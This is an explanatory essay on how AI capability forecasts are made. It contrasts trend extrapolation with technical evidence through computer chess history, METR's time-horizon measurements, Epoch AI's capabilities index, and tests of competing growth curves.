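# Where forecasts of AI capability progress should come from: trend extrapolation versus direct technical evidence

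## What kinds of evidence can an AI forecast rest on?

An AI forecast is an estimate of what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, or of when they will first be able to do a given thing. Computer scientists have made such forecasts since the 1950s, and governments, investors and AI companies now plan around them. Forecasters often disagree by decades, partly because they start from different evidence. Some use trend extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past values of some measure and extending it. Others prefer technical evidence about how a method works, and reason from that to what the method will or won't achieve. This evidence can come from experiments, theory or known limits on resources.

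The targets of forecasts vary just as much. The most modest is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks for AI models. Anyone can check such a forecast when the next model comes out. A real-world ability, such as keeping a small firm's accounts without supervision, is harder to define, because somebody must decide what counts as doing it and how many mistakes to allow. A date for human-level AI is the hardest to define, and the wording of the question can matter more than anything the forecaster knows. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, cites a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to use, was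 2116, 69 years later. Framing the same question differently can move the answers by another ten to fifteen years.

A forecast can rest on roughly four kinds of evidence. Output trends are series of past results, such as benchmark scores, chess ratings, or time horizons (the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate). Input trends track what goes into the systems, chiefly computing power and money. Technical evidence concerns the method itself. Expert judgement is a person's own estimate, usually based on an unstated mixture of the other three. An output trend is direct evidence about the next value of the same measure. Using it to predict a date for human-level AI also requires an argument about how the measure relates to that ability, which curve-fitting cannot provide.

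### Straight lines and S-curves

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period of time, as in 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. On an ordinary graph, this growth looks almost flat at first and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by a fixed factor such as ten, it forms a straight line, which is easy to extend.

A test score can't grow like that for long, because it has a ceiling. The chess rating system shows what happens instead. As the computer scientist Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, explains, a player rated x points above an opponent should on average take this share of the points in a series of games:

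p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Bx)), where B = (ln 10) / 400

A lead of 200 Elo points gives an expected win rate of just under 76 per cent. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so the rating is a logarithmic scale of those odds.

If a program starts 800 rating points behind a human player who never improves, and the program gains 50 points a year, its expected score against that player is 1 per cent at the start, 9 per cent after eight years, 50 per cent after sixteen, 91 per cent after twenty-four and 99 per cent after thirty-two. The program improves at a constant pace, but its score follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Extending a straight line through the first eight years of scores would give an estimate of about forty more years to reach 50 per cent, when the program needs only eight. Near the maximum, scores saturate, meaning that they stop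 distinguishing between models. Between years twenty-four and thirty-two, the odds in the program's favour rise tenfold, but its score rises by only eight percentage points. Sarma and colleagues report that leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

### The inside view and the outside view

In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished between knowing the details of the case at hand and knowing how similar cases turned out, a distinction AI forecasters still argue over. People rely on the details even when they have few of them, and neglect the record of similar cases even when they have it. In planning, this leads to chronic optimism, which Kahneman and Tversky called the planning fallacy. For example, a building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each snag is unlikely, but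 if there are ten independent snags, each with a 5 per cent chance, the chance of avoiding them all is only about 60 per cent.

They proposed starting from the average for similar cases and adjusting it for the details only as far as the forecaster's past accuracy warrants. Suppose an editor expects a manuscript to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type average 4,000. The editor believes that, shown two manuscripts, he would pick the better seller 80 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, so they rescale his accuracy to make guessing 0 and a perfect record 1, which gives 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast is the average plus 0.6 of the gap between it and his estimate, or 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. An editor with no skill should forecast 4,000 for every book.

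An inside view is a forecast reasoned from the particulars of the case, and an outside view is a forecast based on how similar cases turned out. Kahneman and Tversky had called these internal and external approaches, but the terms that stuck come from *Timid choices and bold forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993). Kahneman once belonged to a team that was writing a textbook, and an expert on the team gave much the same estimate of the time needed as everyone else. When Kahneman then asked him about other teams, the expert said that about 40 per cent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight, according to Collins in *The outside view*. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman called the accuracy of that outside view a fluke that proved nothing. He claimed only that a well-chosen set of similar cases gives a forecast that is roughly right.

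The difficulty for AI is finding a set of comparable past cases. Kahneman and Tversky conceded that some questions, such as when leukaemia will be cured, are essentially unique, so the expert has only the particulars of the case to go on. The date of human-level AI looks like another such question. Kahneman and Tversky also said that nobody had systematically tested their correction procedure.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, listed the things he had heard people call an outside view. They included counting similar past cases, extrapolating trends, deferring to surveys or markets, averaging several methods, adjusting an estimate for suspected bias, and feeling that a claim sounds too much like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a set of past cases at all. He objected that people who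 call a hunch "the outside view" get undeserved credit from research on counting past cases. He asked people to drop the labels "outside view" and "inside view" and name the method they are using.

The point about borrowed credit seems right. The labels still distinguish looking at patterns from looking at mechanisms, but they don't divide the evidence about AI into two separate groups. For example, trend extrapolation appears on both of Kokotajlo's lists. It counts as an inside view once the forecaster argues for extending that particular trend rather than another.

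### What a trend line assumes

Extrapolating a trend always requires an argument that its causes will continue, even if nobody states it. If benchmark scores rose over five years because companies spent more on computing each year, then extending the line assumes that the spending will continue and keep buying the same improvement. The data points contain no information about either assumption. Kahneman and Tversky noticed that experts similarly tend to assume normal conditions without saying so, and give ranges that are too narrow as a result.

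Technical evidence is often a trend line too, but plotted against something other than time. Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, made it play against itself with different limits on how far ahead it could look. According to Regan, each extra ply (one move by one side) added a steady 200 rating points or so at shallow depths. A later experiment by Thompson and Joe Condon found that the gain shrank beyond seven ply. An experiment on a method can therefore still produce a slope that a forecaster extends too far. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a language model's error to its size, data or computation, are the same type of evidence. To get a date from a slope per ply, the forecaster also needs an input trend, in this case how quickly better hardware will allow deeper search.

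In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) says he thinks extrapolation is often the more reliable approach for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. Tasks that it can't yet do have no trend to extrapolate, so he would reason from their difficulty, using the human brain's computing power and training data as a guide. One of his examples of failed extrapolation is an influential 2013 economics paper by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who held that computers could do only what a programmer could spell out in rules, a view that neural networks overturned within a decade.

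The example is weaker than it looks, because Frey and Osborne fitted no curve in that passage. They assumed that future systems would resemble present ones, which is a mistaken claim about how a method works. Reasoning from first principles can also depend on a trend. Erdil's best-known example of such reasoning is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who in 1999 estimated that the brain performs about 10^16 operations per second and forecast human-level AI for 2029. To get a date from that estimate, Kurzweil had to extend Moore's law, the long trend of cheaper computing. So forecasts from trends and forecasts from technical evidence differ in degree, according to how much they rely on a curve continuing and how much on knowing why it should.

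### Computer chess, 1957 to 1997

Chess is a useful test case for these kinds of evidence because the forecasts are on record and the outcome is known. In November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, gave an address written with Allen Newell, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it. Their evidence, quoted at length in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), was a handful of programs. One proved theorems, another learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one played decent checkers, and several knew the rudiments of chess. They admitted that successful examples were "still very few". The forecast relied on technical evidence and expert judgement, without a series of past results. A computer did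 eventually beat the world champion, but thirty years later than they predicted, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997. An unnamed chess player on the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* page recalls reading about the program behind the forecast and laughing, out of knowing too much about chess, and in this case knowledge of the task was a better basis for a forecast than knowledge of the machines.

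In 1968 David Levy, an International Master, bet the AI pioneer John McCarthy that no program would beat him in a chess match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978, beating the program Chess 4.7 by 3½–1½ in the deciding match, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. In 1973, according to a note on the book-swapping site PaperBackSwap, he had also said that no program was likely to earn his own title before the turn of the century and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. He cited two decades without conceptual progress. But by Regan's account, the machine Hitech passed 2400, the rating that title requires, in 1988, and a year later Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, beat Levy 4–0. Levy's longer forecast failed because chess programs turned out not to need the conceptual progress he was waiting for.

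In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter made a related error by relying on argument alone. He speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and might prefer to talk about poetry. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, points out that Deep Blue could not answer the question "What is checkmate?" Hofstadter was reasoning about what chess demands of a human mind, but a machine succeeded at it by a different method.

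Extending the trend in chess ratings would have given a better forecast than any of these men made, though in 1957 there were no ratings to extend. Moravec's *ROBOT* (1998) charts the best programs' rise from about 800 in 1956, a beginner's level, to over 2700 in 1997. A line through the 800 and the 2400 of 1988 rises 50 points a year and reaches Kasparov's rating of roughly 2800 in 1996. A line from the same start through the first ratings above 2200, in the early 1980s (taken here as 1982), rises 54 points a year and reaches him in 1993. Deep Blue lost its first match to Kasparov 4–2 in February 1996 (Internet Chess Club, 2025) and won the rematch the following year, so the two estimates are off by one to four years, which is very good. But they were made in hindsight, and the research group AI Impacts warns that the sources for the earliest ratings are unreliable.

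Moravec attributes the steady rise in chess ratings mostly to a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences that the machines could explore. By Regan's figures, looking one ply further takes about six times the work with the standard method of skipping hopeless moves. Six to the ninth power is about ten million, so the extra speed let the machines look about nine plies further. At Thompson's 200 points per ply, that makes 1,800 points, against an actual rise of about 1,900. The agreement is partly luck, since the later plies added fewer points and better scoring of positions made up some of the difference. Still, a forecaster in 1982 could have made this calculation in advance, using Thompson's points per ply and a guess about future hardware.

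People who had far better technical evidence than that still disagreed. In 1990, two groups with roots at Carnegie Mellon University published projections, and Murray Campbell co-wrote both papers. Hans Berliner's group concluded from extensive self-play experiments that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a champion in the foreseeable future. Feng-hsiung Hsu's group, which was building Deep Thought, projected that deeper search would produce a rating of 3400. Regan judges that Deep Blue's performance was between the two projections. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, Kurzweil used the growth of processing power to predict that same year that a computer would beat the champion by 1998. He was right, but he made many forecasts, and it is easy to pick out a correct one afterwards.

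The success of trend extrapolation in chess doesn't show that it beats expert judgment in general. The rules stayed fixed for forty years, and faster machines kept improving play throughout with the same basic method of search. Chess also had an unusually good rating scale, anchored by thousands of human players and with no ceiling close by, whereas most AI benchmarks stop at 100 per cent. A game in which progress had slowed in 1975 would be equally good evidence, but fewer people would retell its story.

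## How is a capability trend measured and extended?

Two groups have built measures of AI progress that have no fixed maximum. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon, measured in human working time. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. Both groups plot their results against release dates and extend the trend.

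### From human working time to a time horizon

METR's method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which uses 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

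To get these times, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them on the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours, whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. For 21 tasks without usable timings, the researchers estimated the length.

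Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR counts every attempt as a success or a failure. For each model separately, it fits this formula:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a task takes a human, and p is the model's chance of completing it. METR chooses h and β so that the formula matches the model's record as closely as possible. When t equals h, the part inside the outer brackets is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The number β sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. This is the chess-rating formula again, with the task as the opponent and the logarithm of its length as the opponent's rating.

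As an example, take a model with a horizon of 320 minutes and suppose that β is 0.86, using natural logarithms. Its chance on a 32-minute task is 88 per cent, and its chance on a 640-minute task is 36 per cent. Turning the formula round gives the task length for any success rate:

t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For a success rate of 80 per cent, the horizon comes to 64 minutes, a fifth of the 50 per cent horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 per cent horizons.

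A horizon of 320 minutes refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works, since AI systems usually finish much faster. The model's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

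The horizon also depends on how the curve is fitted. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its horizon fell from twelve hours to nine. The formula allows for almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few real ones flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve drops to 50 per cent at a longer task length. Using other reasonable curves changed this model's horizon by a factor of about 1.5. The note also reports that METR had just removed a penalty term that mistakenly made every curve too shallow. Removing it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent.

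Any single horizon estimate is therefore rough. The table METR (2026) published in January with version 1.1 of its task suite, before that correction, lists a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. In a separate note that month (METR, 2026), a METR researcher said they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

### The line through the horizons

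The second step is a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons:

log h = a + b × (release date)

The doubling time is log 2 divided by the slope b. Kwa and colleagues estimated it at 207 days for models released between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 166 to 240. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.4 a year. The 80 per cent horizons doubled at almost the same pace, every 204 days.

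"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" places more trust in the slope of its trend line than in any single model's time horizon, because most of the measurement error is common to all the models. If the hour-long tasks in the suite are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too high, and the line moves up but its slope stays the same. Even if every horizon were ten times too long, the error would be only 3.3 doublings, which would shift a forecast date by just under two years.

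Errors in task-time estimates change the trend's slope when they affect short and long tasks differently. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, and got a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. They suspect that the time estimates for SWE-bench's easiest problems are too low, since the annotators imagined an engineer who already knew the code. This would understate the ability of weaker models and make the trend steeper. METR's longest tasks could have a similar problem. Of the 31 tasks in the January suite that take a person at least eight hours, only five had measured human times.

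A straight line on a logarithmic scale also assumes exponential growth. METR tried linear and hyperbolic fits as well, and the exponential fitted much better. However, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons, and the curve had already passed its steepest point.

Kwa and colleagues extended their line to a horizon of 167 hours, a month of human work. Their central estimate for reaching it was mid-2029, with an 80 per cent interval about two years wide. The latest model in the study, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025. Reaching 167 hours from there takes 6.5 doublings, which gives a date of December 2028. This date is half a year earlier because o3 lay above the fitted line. Starting from o3 makes sense if progress has sped up, but the line is the better starting point if o3 was just well suited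 to the test.

The two-year interval covers chance variation in the tasks, attempts and models, along with some choices in the fitting. Kwa and colleagues say most of their uncertainty is about things the interval doesn't cover, namely whether the trend will change and whether the tasks resemble real work. Other studies' bands cover different sources of error, so two bands of the same width can reflect different uncertainties. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, extends METR's line with bands that show only how much the result depends on which models are in the fit.

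### Which years to fit

METR's January table gives three doubling times, depending on how far back the fit goes. The table below starts from the 320-minute time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and extends it using each doubling time.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years | Date of a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
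| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours | 70 hours | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours | 255 hours | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times | 93 hours | about 1,600 hours | February 2027 |

All three forecasts use the same method, the same starting value and overlapping data. The highest forecast is nearly five times the lowest after one year and 23 times the lowest after two. The one-year gap is already slightly wider than the whole confidence interval around the starting value, so for a forecast more than a year ahead, the choice of data window matters more than the accuracy of the latest measurement.

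The case for using a short window is that older models were developed by a process that is no longer in use. *METR Time Horizons* argues from recent data that horizons now grow about tenfold a year. Its author also expects a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on rewards for good results, takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing. Since the process may change again, there is also reason not to extend the short-window trend very far.

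A trend fitted over a longer window rests on more data and changes less when the tasks change. Kwa and colleagues put little confidence in their own 2024–2025 trend because it rested on seven models. When METR moved to its larger task suite in January 2026, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, partly because the oldest models kept their old values. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35 and 57 per cent and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. With a starting horizon of 320 minutes, that revision alone raises the one-year forecast from 25 hours to 37. The doubling times have changed less since then. A chart by Dror Poleg, based on METR's results file with models up to April 2026, shows 188 days overall and 129 since 2023.

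Claude Opus 4.6 appeared in February 2026, 73 days after Opus 4.5. The three rates imply horizons of 6.9, 7.9 and 9.4 hours for that date. METR measured almost exactly 12 hours, which seems to favour the fastest rate, but the figure fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the tasks whose descriptions are public. It fell mainly because the model had done very well on a few public machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop shows how far a few tasks can move a result. If so, one release isn't enough to distinguish the three rates.

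The one-year forecasts will be even harder to check. METR warns that measurements from its current suite are unreliable above 16 hours, and all three forecasts for November 2026 are higher than that.

Doublings of the time horizon may not all represent equal advances. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. It finds that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI models, and that the usual assumption holds fairly well outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

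Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. They calculated an ability score for each model without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these scores nearly matched the horizons from METR's type of fit, and they were closer to those than to Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons. METR's line may therefore be a better guide to how fast models are improving at these tasks than to their actual horizons in minutes.

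### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

Epoch AI's approach does without human timings altogether. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a formula to whole benchmark scores:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the capability of the AI model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The formula has the same shape as METR's, but the difficulties come from the scores themselves.

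The method works because some models are tested on more than one benchmark. Suppose that α is 1 for two benchmarks, and that an old model scores 73 per cent on the easier one and 27 per cent on the harder one. The formula places it one unit above the first and one unit below the second. A new model, tested only on the harder benchmark, scores 73 per cent, which places it one unit above that benchmark and therefore two units above the old model on the same scale. Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and looked for the set of values whose predicted scores came closest to the actual ones.

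The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, and were fixed by reference to one benchmark, WinoGrande. On this scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The fit uses neither release dates nor computing power, so the roughly straight line that the best models' scores follow over time is a finding rather than an assumption. The line rises by 0.55 units a year (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between the scores of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

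To give the units a meaning, Ho and colleagues matched them to METR's horizons:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

By this formula, a gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 each year, so the horizon doubles about every four months. That is close to METR's rate since 2023, but it isn't independent support for that rate because the formula was fitted to METR's data.

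Ho and colleagues also ran a backtest, which checks a method on past data left out of the fit. They fitted a line to models released before September 2024, and its forecast for later models was slightly too low. They chose this date as a hard test because OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, that month. A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. Every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

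An automated search for a bend in the trend line found one in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. On its own this is weak evidence of acceleration, because the same procedure detected an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average in simulated data that had none. If the date is right, reasoning models can't be the whole cause, because the first ones appeared five months later.

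The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method on a more convenient scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One unit in the paper is about 24 ECI points, so 0.55 units a year is about 13 points. Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 and estimated that the record score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. It warned that the data from before 2023 are very uncertain. Using data up to about September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the rate since September 2024 has been 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training.

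Forecasters should take all their scores from a single edition of the index, because each new benchmark result changes the whole fit. Epoch AI scored Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99 in an earlier edition and 153.06 in a later one. At 14 points a year, that difference amounts to more than three weeks of progress.

### Testing eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the fullest test of how to extend these trends. It covers four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a measure Epoch AI built from several sets of mathematics problems, and another it built from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, where y is the measure and t is the time in years.

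| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | A constant pace |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump and a new pace with the new method |
| Piecewise line | A line with at most one break, placed by the fit | A change of pace on some date |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
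| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Growth by a fixed factor in each period |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite value on the date t₀ |

Because the horizons are already expressed as logarithms, a single straight line through them represents METR's ordinary exponential trend. An exponential curve through them represents faster than exponential growth, with a doubling time that keeps shrinking.

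A flexible curve will fit any set of points fairly well, so Epoch AI judged the curves on data left out of the fit. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a cut-off date, used it to predict later ones and recorded the errors. Then it added the next model to the fit and repeated this until the data ran out. This method, called an expanding-window backtest, roughly simulates a forecaster who updates with each release. The first cut-off was January 2024 for the time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML.

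The main score was the error over the following six months, a period Epoch AI had chosen in advance. Epoch AI squared the errors, averaged them and took the square root, so one large miss counted for more than several small ones. It also dropped data points to see whether the ranking of the curves would change. Companies now release models more often, which can look like faster progress, so Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. One used only record-setting models, for example, and another used the best score available on each day. The broad conclusions held in all four.

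Progress had clearly sped up on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Across the three, the best fit came from drawing separate lines for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests that this may be because WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. But the WeirdML data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

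The three measures on which progress sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics. Answers in these fields are easy to check automatically, which makes the fields well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI therefore doubts that the same acceleration occurred in every field, and someone forecasting progress in legal work, for example, should hesitate to assume that the faster trend applies there.

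The backtest doesn't settle the shape of the curve for longer forecasts either, because a good score at six months is a reason to trust a curve for only about six months. On any single measure, several of the accelerating curves did about as well as the two straight lines. Their forecasts are similar over six months but differ greatly over several years, since one of the accelerating curves becomes infinite on a particular date.

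### What knowing the method adds

The split depends on whether the developer trained the model to reason, which is technical evidence that a release date alone can't provide. In December 2024, o1 scored 142.7 on the ECI. The best model without reasoning training, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was released six days earlier and scored 135.2. That gap equals more than a year of progress at the slower rate. The following February, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model. At Epoch AI's later rates, extending the reasoning line from o1 gives about 145 for that date, and extending the other line from Gemini 2.0 Flash gives about 136. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, so a forecaster who knew which type of model it was would have come much closer.

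Some of this advantage comes from hindsight. The backtest excluded later scores from each fit, but the people who chose the list of curves in 2026 already knew that reasoning models had become dominant. In 2024 they might have split the models by size or company instead. Epoch AI also concedes that the reasoning label doesn't isolate a single change. Developers began using more reinforcement learning and letting models use more computing power on each answer in the same few months, so the data can't show which of these changes mattered.

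The label was available at the time, though, so we can estimate what a forecaster could have done with it. By the end of December 2024, two reasoning models had set records, o1-mini in September and o1 three months later. On the scores in Epoch AI's latest table, a line through the pair rises by 23 points a year, far above the 14 points a year that followed. Extended to August 2025, when GPT-5 appeared, that line gives a score of 157. The line for other models, which rises by 6 points a year, gives 139. GPT-5 scored 150, so a forecaster who had noticed the new method would have been 7 points too high, and one who had kept to the line for other models would have been 11 points too low.

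## When does a capability trend mislead?

A trend line can mislead even without a change as visible as the arrival of reasoning models. Sometimes the error comes from the curve or the test rather than from the models.

### Several curves through the same points

An S-curve and an exponential are almost identical at first. When a logistic curve (the standard S-curve) has reached a fraction f of its ceiling, its value is (1 − f) times that of the exponential it first followed. At 1 per cent of the ceiling it is 1 per cent below the exponential, and at 10 per cent it is 10 per cent below. It falls to half the exponential only at the halfway point, where it is steepest. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from about half the estimate to more than double it, so a few measurements with that much uncertainty can't reveal a slowdown much before halfway.

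METR rejects a logistic curve for its time horizons because it sees no sign that growth is slowing. It also says that when the data cover only the early part of such a curve, small changes in them give "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. The second argument is sound, but it weakens the first, because the early part of a logistic curve also shows no sign of slowing.

Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They took 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and fitted this curve:

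h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here h is the time horizon, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The fit put the steepest point at 6 June 2025. The curve's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential, but the comparison is unfair to METR's curve, as Ge and colleagues concede. The S-curve has an extra parameter, and they fitted it to minimise errors in minutes, whereas METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Measuring errors in minutes gives nearly all the weight to the latest models. A curve that gave GPT-2 a horizon of two minutes instead of about two seconds would be wrong by a factor of sixty, but that mistake would add only about a fiftieth as much to the squared error as a 10 per cent miss on GPT-5.

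The paper gives no figure for the ceiling, but we can estimate it from the date of the curve's steepest point, 6 June 2025. At that point the expression in brackets is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h = γ/2, and the ceiling γ is twice the horizon on that date. Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of o3, released that April, at about 110 minutes, and METR put that of GPT-5, released in August, at 137 minutes. A straight line between them gives 122 minutes for 6 June and a ceiling of about four hours. The ceiling can hardly be above four and a half hours, because the curve would then have passed GPT-5's level two months before GPT-5 was released.

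METR's results soon exceeded that. In December 2025, a month after the last model in the fit came out, METR had already added Claude Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of about five hours. On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the preprint's date, it added Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview followed in May at 16 hours or more.

Some of this overshoot comes from a change of test. The figures for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are from METR's larger task suite of January 2026, which also gave GPT-5 a longer horizon than the old suite had. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models on both suites and found that a doubling on the old one corresponded to a 2.3-fold rise on the new one. At that rate, the four-hour ceiling becomes about seven hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that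 the 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes without the public tasks. The Opus 4.6 result therefore doesn't refute the curve by itself, but the Mythos Preview result very probably does, because it is more than twice the converted ceiling.

Extending the exponential worked better, though the resulting forecast seems to have been too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* calculated at the start of 2026 that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. It forecast 24 hours to allow for a possible speed-up, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached about a working week on METR's newest tasks. If that means 40 hours, the result is at the top of the forecast range,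 although METR had changed its tasks again by then.

Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile forecasts of continued exponential growth are. They said that such growth was plausible and that they were not offering a rigorous forecast of their own. The ceiling their curve predicted turned out to be wrong, which is evidence against the curve, but METR's data at the time couldn't rule out a plateau.

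Their second model is harder to dismiss. It treats the horizon as a product of two abilities:

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

The base ability b and the reasoning ability r each follow their own S-curve, and r is zero for models without reasoning training. If both factors double in a year, the horizon quadruples. Once base ability levels off, the horizon only doubles, and once both level off, it stops growing unless a third technology arrives. In the fit, base ability grows fastest on 21 November 2024 and reasoning ability on 6 June 2026. After June 2026, the reasoning factor can at most double.

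This model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so results from before then can't show which forecast is better. A fair test would compare models from before and after that date on the same tasks. The disagreement is about whether another advance as large as reasoning training will arrive in time to sustain the exponential. Ge and colleagues say that only knowledge of the field can answer that. Anyone who extends the exponential assumes that one will arrive in time, because such advances have kept coming so far.

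### When the test stops working

To estimate a time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model completes and some that it fails. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original figures took people eight hours or less. When a model completes many of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to set a firm upper bound, so the interval for Opus 4.6 reached 66 hours. Lee, who quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy", concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 may be a statistical artefact.

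*How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's formula almost guarantees that a new model will stay on the trend line if it solves just one more task. The fall in Opus 4.6's estimate suggests that this is a fair worry about the longest time horizons, though it can't explain a trend that runs from seconds to hours.

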